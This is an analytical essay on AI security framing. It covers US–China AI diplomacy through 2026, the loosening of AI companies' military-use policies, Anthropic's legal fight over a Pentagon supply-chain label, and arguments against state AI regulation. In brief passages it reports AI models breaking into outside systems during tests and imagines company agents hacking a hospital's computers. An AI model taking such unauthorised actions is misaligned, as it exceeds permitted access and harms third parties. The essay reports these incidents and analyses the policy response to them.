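Even a successful appeal to humanity could be dangerous. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object that someone still has to decide what counts as humanity, what threatens it and what measures are necessary. The most powerful states and institutions would probably make those decisions and could present their own interests as everyone's. Existential security might then become the practice of "a global security elite". Governments have justified violence in the name of humanity and civilization before, and have sometimes excluded people they called savages from humanity.

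Corry, who developed the concept of riskification, also worries about combining risks with threats. If governments may use emergency powers against anything that could one day destroy civilization, the emergency has no clear end. Hobson and Corry cite *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as an example, a 2019 paper in which Nick Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance as protection against technologies that might let a few people cause a catastrophe.

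The Acheson-Lilienthal Report shows why the objection matters in practice. It proposed an authority that would have controlled the world's uranium and researched both peaceful and warlike uses of atomic energy. An equivalent body for AI might own the largest data centres and be the only organization allowed to build the most capable systems. Katzke and Futerman's warning about the few people who would control an American superintelligence would also apply to that body. An agreement that nobody builds a superintelligence would create less power to abuse, though governments would still have to watch chips, data centres and perhaps researchers to enforce it.

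This is a reason to decide in advance who could inspect, overrule or dissolve an international authority. It doesn't justify a national project, which would also concentrate power and would have fewer foreign governments to restrain it. Sears came to share some of the concern. In a 2020 exchange that Belfield published, Sears asked who defines humanity "and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had glossed over the differences between communities.

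## Did race framing prevent US–China cooperation on AI risk?

Race framing, which describes AI as a contest that either the United States or China will win and the other will lose, did not completely prevent the two countries from cooperating on AI risk. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss it, and in September 2026 their presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. Critics say the framing closed off cooperation on shared dangers, and a weaker version of that claim could still be true. Or the framing may have done little harm, for either of two reasons.

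| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure: the framing made cooperation impossible | No official talks or agreements while race talk dominates | Any official agreement on AI risk |
| Delay: the framing made cooperation late and narrow | Agreements that leave out anything affecting who is ahead | Equally late and narrow agreements on subjects without a race story |
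| Symptom: the framing reflected a rivalry that would have had the same effect anyway | AI talks that stop and start with the rest of the relationship | AI talks stalling while other talks go ahead |
| Attention: the framing made leaders care about AI, so talks became possible | Senior officials taking up AI risk because they see AI as strategic | Leaders who talk about the race and ignore the risks |

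Several of these could be partly true at once. Race framing might have led a president to join talks and also limited what the president was willing to discuss.

### From Bletchley to Lima

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China attended, even though Washington had tightened its chip controls two weeks earlier and some British Conservatives wanted their government to cancel China's invitation. China signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not bind its signatories to any specific measure.

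Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would discuss AI. They also restored military contacts that Beijing had cut off in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who also led American policy on chip controls, represented the White House. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no second round. But at the United Nations that year, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI.

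In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two presidents had jointly accepted a limit on a use of AI. The concession was small, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, and the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022. Still, only two months earlier, China had declined to endorse an international document on military AI that included a similar principle.

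### A bad year for governments

China signed the statement that concluded the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned countries against partnering with authoritarian governments on AI. Race framing explains the warning better than it explains the refusal, because the Trump administration also opposed AI regulation in cases unrelated to China.

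The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, recommended countering Chinese influence in international bodies that govern AI. Three days later, in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and presented a Chinese plan for global AI governance. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China was offering cooperation, but through a new organization that it would help design and probably host. Washington was unlikely to join such an organization even without a race.

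Unofficial talks continued. Experts from Tsinghua University and American institutions have met since 2019 to discuss AI and international security. According to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Tsinghua's centre CISS, more than 30 people took part in the November 2025 round in Dubai, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. They used hypothetical scenarios to sort AI risks into tiers, and compared what each side meant by "loss of control". In a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on red lines for AI, such as a ban on systems copying themselves without human approval.

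These meetings are evidence against the claim that race framing stopped Chinese and American experts from talking. They can't show that officials would have acted on the experts' conclusions in a calmer period. Unofficial dialogues often survive because no participant can commit a government to anything.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Two years after Geneva, Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to start a new government dialogue on AI. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirming the agreement the following week. The White House had not formally announced it by then, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted, although Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

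Bessent used the race to justify cooperation with China. He told an interviewer that the United States could hold AI talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators, before the September summit, said Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Each side could therefore present the meeting at home as a result of its own strength, which may have made it easier for both to attend.

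Specialists disagreed about how much the Beijing summit had changed. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the summit's new institutions for managing shared vulnerabilities a profound but little-noticed achievement. Fudan University (2026) wrote that the meeting had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that later meetings would limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. Later events were consistent with all three assessments.

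On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

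Xi then made a state visit to Washington. According to China's account of the talks, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology. The visit seemed at first to have ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on 25 September, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. A day later, both governments published statements announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents.

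The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and said Xi had agreed to the term. China kept using "AI" in its statements. The definition of "incident" matters more, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House fact sheet did not give one. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Washington might regard this as an accident for the company to handle, while Beijing might suspect an attack. A channel is most useful in a case like this, but only if both sides have agreed beforehand that such cases require a call.

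EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that no public document specified who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, a technical failure could look like an attack.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

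Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the dialogue would meet by November. Xinhua (2026) reported in *Urgent* that the "next round" would be in November, which suggests that both governments counted the New York talks as the first.

In a speech reported on 10 or 11 November, Bessent said the United States had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him and adds that the two governments were still setting up the incident channel. On 17 November neither government had announced a date for the dialogue, and by early December there was still no public sign that officials had held a separate session. They may have met privately or decided that the presidents' next meeting was enough.

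That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted about an hour. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He also said they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent described a more specific result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes a sentence in which he said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a missile-defence system that has seconds to react, but the second might not. A promise covering all military decisions would go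 well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, and the American side reported an agreement on its military use. But nobody has published a text, a definition of an incident or a date for the next session of the dialogue. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

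### Slowing down, up to a point

Some company leaders wanted more than a hotline. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a slowdown in which democracies would give up no more than their lead over China. In the final step, governments would seek coordination with Beijing.

American officials gave the same reason for not slowing down at all. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is fairly direct evidence for the delay hypothesis, because the race argument limited both what an influential safety advocate proposed and what a senior official would accept.

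But China was only part of the administration's objection. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, had said in September that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. The administration also asked the G20, most of whose members are not America's rivals, to leave AI ungoverned. Officials with these views would probably have rejected an international limit on AI even if China had been years behind.

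A slowdown that included China would also need rules about what to limit and a way to check compliance. In November, Bessent expected the dialogue to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject, and EconoTimes mentions no plan to discuss the pace of development.

### Subjects that rivals could share

Governments had possible subjects for cooperation. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined what could go wrong in joint research between American and Chinese researchers. It might help a rival build more dangerous AI, reveal secrets, or let someone do harm, for example by tampering with shared software. They found that research on verification and on shared protocols might be suitable for cooperation. For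 example, a method for confirming how a data centre uses its chips without exposing the model inside it would be of little use unless both governments trusted how the method was built.

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. Documents from both countries expressed concern about the transparency and reliability of AI systems. This overlap might be smaller than it looks, because Chinese official texts connect "safety" with social stability, a goal an American delegation would not want to help with.

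Neither paper can show why governments didn't take up these subjects sooner. But both weaken the argument that cooperation stayed narrow because the two countries had nothing useful to discuss. The incident channel, which appeared the year after the researchers published, is close to what they meant by a shared protocol.

American and Chinese scientists kept working together. In 2025, WIRED counted 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, up from 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, too small a drop to be evidence of a collapse. Collaboration had grown much faster earlier, roughly quadrupling between 2010 and 2021, according to Stanford's AI Index.

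These counts cover all AI research, and safety is such a small part of it that joint safety papers could have multiplied or disappeared without visibly changing the total. A useful measure would be the share of AI safety papers each year since 2017 that had authors in both countries. It should separate Chinese scientists working in China from those working in the United States, because only those in China have to work across the political divide. Even then, a fall in the share might reflect visa rules, funding restrictions or Chinese universities' growing independence rather than what politicians said about a race.

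### What Chinese participants say, and what Beijing does

Critics of the race framing argue that it made it harder for people in China to argue for safeguards. An official in Beijing who proposes stricter testing has to persuade colleagues that the United States won't take advantage of the delay. Those colleagues can easily cite American promises of "global dominance" as evidence that it will.

The argument that race framing prevented cooperation is plausible, but public testimony for it is thin and mostly concerns relations between the two countries. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who works on AI governance, said before the Paris summit that the relationship was "falling in the wrong direction" and that this was damaging joint work on AI risk. She blamed the relationship as a whole and did not describe a lost argument inside the Chinese government. Chinese participants also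 have a reason to blame American language when they speak abroad, since doing so is safer than criticizing their own government.

China's domestic policy offers little support for the strong version of the argument. Chinese regulators kept issuing AI rules through the years of race talk, including one that requires AI-generated content to be labeled from September 2025. They might have done more in a calmer political climate, particularly about losing control of advanced systems, but the published rules don't show what officials proposed and then dropped.

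Beijing has also held back from security talks with Washington for reasons unrelated to how Americans describe AI. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because Washington was selling weapons to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis hotlines make it safer for American forces to operate near China.

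China also prefers the United Nations as the forum for AI governance. Asked in September 2026 whether the new dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide, Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has more support there, especially among developing countries, than it would have in a two-sided negotiation with a stronger AI power. It would probably still prefer the UN if American officials stopped talking about a race.

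### Which explanation fits?

The foreclosure hypothesis fails because Bletchley, Geneva, Lima and the three summits of 2026 all took place after the race framing had become common in Washington. Its defenders could narrow it to the claim that the framing prevented serious cooperation, such as limits on the most powerful systems. That would turn it into the delay hypothesis, and they would still need evidence that serious cooperation was available.

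Rivalry explains the timing better than race talk does. American officials spoke of a race in 2024, when the Geneva talks led nowhere, and still did in 2026, when the presidents agreed to a dialogue. Because race talk stayed much the same, it can't by itself explain why cooperation stalled and then resumed. The rest of the relationship did change. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on military crisis communications, a two-month extension of the trade truce, and cooperation on chemicals used to make fentanyl. Cooperation on AI advanced alongside cooperation on subjects that aren't framed as a race, as the symptom hypothesis predicts.

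The Lima statement fits it less well, because Biden and Xi agreed on AI and nuclear weapons while China was still refusing to discuss nuclear arms control. The focus on AI may have made agreement easier, since the statement required neither country to reduce its arsenal.

The effect of chip controls on cooperation is harder to judge. China's objection to American restrictions took up part of the Geneva meeting, and race thinking partly motivated those restrictions. But the Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though Washington had tightened them again three days earlier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a brief hug and a fragile rapprochement. When both presidents wanted good relations for other reasons, the controls did not prevent talks. They may still have kept China from sharing technical information, because China could expect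 Washington to use it to find further weaknesses.

The best support for the delay hypothesis is that no agreement the two governments have announced would slow either country's most advanced AI, limit its computing power or let the other inspect a laboratory. One would expect this from governments protecting their chances in a race, but also from rivals who distrust each other on every subject, or from an American administration that opposes regulation.

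The attention hypothesis also has some support, though more for security framing in general than for race framing. Washington proposed the alert system for incidents that threaten national security, and the treasury secretary ran the talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argue safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument can persuade someone who cares only about competing, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible in the talks.

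Leaders may simply have responded to the technology. The Beijing summit came a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking abilities, and by September several companies' models had broken into outside systems during tests. Governments might have wanted a hotline after that even if no one had described AI development as a race.

Race framing probably narrowed cooperation but did not prevent it, and it probably affected the timing less than the general state of US–China relations did. This judgement is quite uncertain because it depends on guessing what the two governments would have done if their officials had described AI differently.

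Internal government records would reduce the guesswork, particularly the American and Chinese instructions for Geneva, any proposals that either side removed before the meeting, and the reasons it gave. Interviews with Chinese officials who favored stricter safeguards could test the claim that American language weakened their position, if they could speak freely. Researchers could also compare the dates of statements about a race with the dates on which the two governments scheduled or cancelled talks on AI, nuclear weapons, drugs and climate change. If those statements were especially harmful to cooperation on AI, AI talks should have been disrupted more than the others when the statements became more frequent or forceful.

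The incident channel will be a more practical test of whether China and the United States can cooperate on AI risk when relations are tense. The two countries already have military hotlines, which Beijing has sometimes left unanswered in a crisis. If a Chinese official answers an AI alert during a dispute over Taiwan, that will show that cooperation on AI risk depends less on the rest of the relationship than it did in 2026.

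## Did security framing justify military AI and weaker regulation?

Critics also blame security framing for the militarization and deregulation of AI in the United States. AI companies dropped limits on military use of their models, and the Pentagon accepted more risk to adopt AI quickly. Companies and politicians also argued against safety rules by saying they would help China win. In both cases, those involved had other reasons as well.

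### How companies came to allow military work

In 2018, after its employees protested against a Pentagon drone project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's rules banned "military and warfare" uses. Over the next thirteen months, four leading companies loosened their rules or took on defence work.

| Date | Company | Change | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
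| January 2024 | OpenAI | Dropped the ban on military uses but kept one on developing weapons | Clearer rules, and cybersecurity work with the Pentagon |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence | Public benefits, such as early warning of military action |
| November 2024 | Meta | Opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors | American security and leadership in open models |
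| December 2024 | OpenAI | Joined the weapons maker Anduril to defend against drones | Protecting troops, and the race with China |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |

Race framing is clearest in the last two rows. OpenAI made its first change without any argument about China. Meta acted three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model, so it had a reason to show its loyalty.

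The war in Ukraine probably contributed to the shift, because it showed what drones and targeting software could do and made defence work more respectable among engineers. But Russia invaded almost two years before OpenAI changed its rules, so the war can't explain the timing by itself. Party politics also explains little of the early changes, since only Google changed its rules after Donald Trump returned to office.

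In June and July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. It initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. OpenAI was then taking in about $10 billion a year, so even the full $200 million would have made little difference to its finances. The companies may have cared more about later contracts, security clearances and officials' goodwill. This commercial motive is hard to separate from the race argument, because promising to help beat China could also help a company win business from a Pentagon worried about China.

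### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the AI strategy he issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". He also ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". This is the best evidence for the militarization charge, because the official in charge openly accepted less reliable systems in exchange for speed.

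Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company refused only two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It thought that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible, and that its model, Claude, was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. A promise to act lawfully would not have settled the disagreement over weapons, because Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons.

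On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to drop both limits. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, labelling it a supply-chain risk and excluding it from government work. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

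Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including business unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal.

In their announcements, Trump and Hegseth both described an American company's terms of service as a danger to American troops, and neither mentioned China. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that officials more typically apply the "supply-chain risk" label to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. The episode was therefore a securitizing move with hardly any AI-race framing, in which officials presented a domestic critic as the threat.

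Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, in which it mainly argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. Government lawyers had since backed away from this argument, and the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic had no such access. Lin also pointed out that Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memo, had emailed Amodei a day after the formal designation to say that they were "very close" to an agreement.

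The federal appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the label (order published by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September they upheld the label by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because Anthropic supported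 AI regulation.

The two courts were partly judging different dangers. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own product and found none. The appeals judges took seriously the possibility that a model would refuse a task during a war. That possibility is a good reason to buy a different model, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

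America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the best case for the Pentagon. It argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight a war, and that a supplier who can withhold or limit a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Few people would want arms manufacturers to approve each military operation. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Switching would have kept those decisions with officials and made the label unnecessary.

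Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

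By then the Pentagon had largely gone ahead without Anthropic. In September, officials expected to move all classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its internal AI portal alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Competition between AI companies therefore also weakened Anthropic's limits, regardless of what officials believed about national security.

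### What counts as safe enough?

Before Hegseth wrote his strategy, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations were helping to lower the standards for military systems. Both researchers were at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. They accused developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing its meaning.

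Khlaaf and Myers West take as their model Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should estimate how likely and how severe an accident would be, and society should then decide, through its democratic institutions, how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people. He did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason why a race with China should excuse AI from similar limits.

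Engineers turn an acceptable level of risk into a requirement for each protective system, such as an emergency shutdown. The lowest of four standard levels allows the system to fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, and the highest allows between 0.001 and 0.01 percent. Stricter levels require more testing. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than 10 percent of the time, testers need about 30 realistic trials without a failure. For 0.01 percent, they need about 30,000.

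A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a safety limit for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind uses the term for something that helps set the limit, when a safety case should show that the system meets it. Other proposals ask developers to argue that a model won't undermine their controls or cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but don't give a numerical limit or specify a use. Such an argument can't show that a model is fit to identify military targets. Aviation regulators similarly have to approve each aircraft design for its own operating conditions because they can't certify vehicles in general.

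This is a convincing criticism of anyone who offers a general safety evaluation as evidence that a model is ready for combat. There is less evidence that the borrowed vocabulary caused the Pentagon to lower its standards. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a Pentagon task force that evaluated models by their general capabilities and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experiments, but they don't identify an official who relaxed a requirement because of a company's safety case. Hegseth dismissed earlier ideas of responsible AI as "utopian idealism" and accepted more risk by rejecting the language of safety, which is nearly the opposite of co-opting it. His strategy fits Khlaaf and Myers West's other claim much better, that race thinking would weaken limits on risk.

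In the Anthropic dispute, safety language supported a limit on military AI. Anthropic said its product was not reliable enough for a specific job, which is the kind of judgement Khlaaf and Myers West want engineers to make. They would still object to how the dispute ended, because neither a company executive's decision nor a defence secretary's memo is the public deliberation Starr had in mind.

### The China argument against regulation

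California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to follow written safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should regulate such models because of AI's importance for American competitiveness and national security. Legislators passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

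Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, objecting that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. He also said California did have a role in regulating AI's national-security risks. Investors had lobbied against the bill, prominent Democrats in Congress opposed it, and California's economy depends heavily on technology companies. Any of these could explain the veto without concerns about China. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

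The China argument was more prominent in the campaign for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium as part of Trump's budget bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1, after several Republicans objected that it would override state laws protecting children and musicians. In December Trump again invoked a race with adversaries in an executive order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order could not repeal those laws, so it gave him less than the moratorium would have.

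Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the reasoning behind such proposals the "Regulation Sacrifice". It assumes that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed makes a country safer. Abiri disputes all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by skipping safeguards might not last. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty. Deregulation may damage security, first through cyberattacks and disinformation, then by making biological weapons easier to build, and eventually through AI that nobody can control. All countries end up less safe if they all reason this way.

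The argument that good regulation often speeds companies up is weaker than Abiri suggests. Most of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and one review that Abiri cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is better evidence that good regulation does companies little harm than that it often speeds them up.

Abiri also defines the opposing view in an extreme form, as the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk. Someone could reject that belief and still think that a particular law would cause more delay than its benefits justified. The effect on security also depends on the rule. If American suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, it becomes harder to build a pathogen with help from any model, but a testing requirement for American developers does not reduce the risk from a Chinese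 model that anyone can download.

Party politics explains one of the clearest cases of federal deregulation. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, saying it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers, so national security had been a legal basis for regulating AI. It was the basis again in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Framing AI as a race makes deregulation easier to defend because it treats delay as the main danger, but security framing in general does not lead to deregulation.

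### What researchers contributed

The closest connection between AI governance research and military AI is that Jason Matheny served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In its 2021 report, the commission urged the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, though it also called for better testing. But Matheny's fellow commissioners included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the Pentagon had its own reasons to want the technology.

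AI governance researchers also helped spread some of the terms that Khlaaf and Myers West criticize. In 2024, for example, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended safety cases for the most capable models, intended to inform developers' and regulators' decisions about those models. That recommendation is weak evidence of support for using the models in weapons.

In the Anthropic case, the policy organizations that took a side mostly opposed the Pentagon. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket lists briefs for Anthropic from the Institute for Progress, the Foundation for American Innovation, and Saif Khan, who had studied chip supply chains at CSET. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief for the government. Someone could support both Anthropic in court and military AI, since the company itself wanted to keep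 selling to the Pentagon.

AI safety advocates were mostly on the losing side of the argument over whether competition with China justified weaker regulation. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047. Amodei wanted strict chip controls and repeatedly warned about Chinese AI, but in June 2025 he publicly opposed the moratorium on state AI regulation. People can accept that the United States must stay ahead without wanting to remove safety rules.

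People who warned about an AI race with China made it easier for others to argue for weaker regulation. A senator who hears from a safety advocate that a Chinese lead would be disastrous may reasonably ask why Congress should slow American companies down at all. This effect was probably small, because companies that stood to profit from the argument were already using it in 2018 and had far more lobbyists than the researchers did.

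## What is the case for working through security institutions?

The policy-leverage defense is the argument that security institutions offered AI safety advocates the most influence over policy. Its strongest form doesn't depend on believing in a race with China. On this view, governments will act on AI whatever safety researchers do, the departments most able to act deal with security, and officials there will take advice from somebody. If people worried about accidents stay away, most of that advice will come from those who fear falling behind.

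### What funders and practitioners said

Open Philanthropy set out much of this argument in 2019, when it explained its founding grant to CSET, the Georgetown think tank. It expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent, and thought the results would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. It worried about "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks early for fear of losing its weapons. It wanted to advise security officials partly because it feared what they might do without advice.

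It also listed reasons for doubt: useful advice might be impossible so early, and the foundation would have to reconsider its support if Jason Matheny, the founding director, left. Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, but the foundation renewed its support five months later (Good Ventures, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, 2021). Because it sought influence over policy, the foundation may have seen his move as more of a success than a setback.

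In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant, describes the kind of result the foundation hoped for. His example begins with the break-up of the Soviet Union, which had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for work that led to a report by Ash Carter and others on the danger. Carnegie's president then arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. The senators introduced legislation that Carter helped draft, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

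Muehlhauser cited the Nunn-Lugar program, in which American money helped former Soviet states dismantle weapons, only as an example of how much technology policy can achieve. The program is also a good reply to the claim that security institutions know only how to compete. But the rivalry was ending by then, so Nunn and Lugar didn't have to persuade anyone to give up a lead over a strong opponent, which many AI safety proposals would require.

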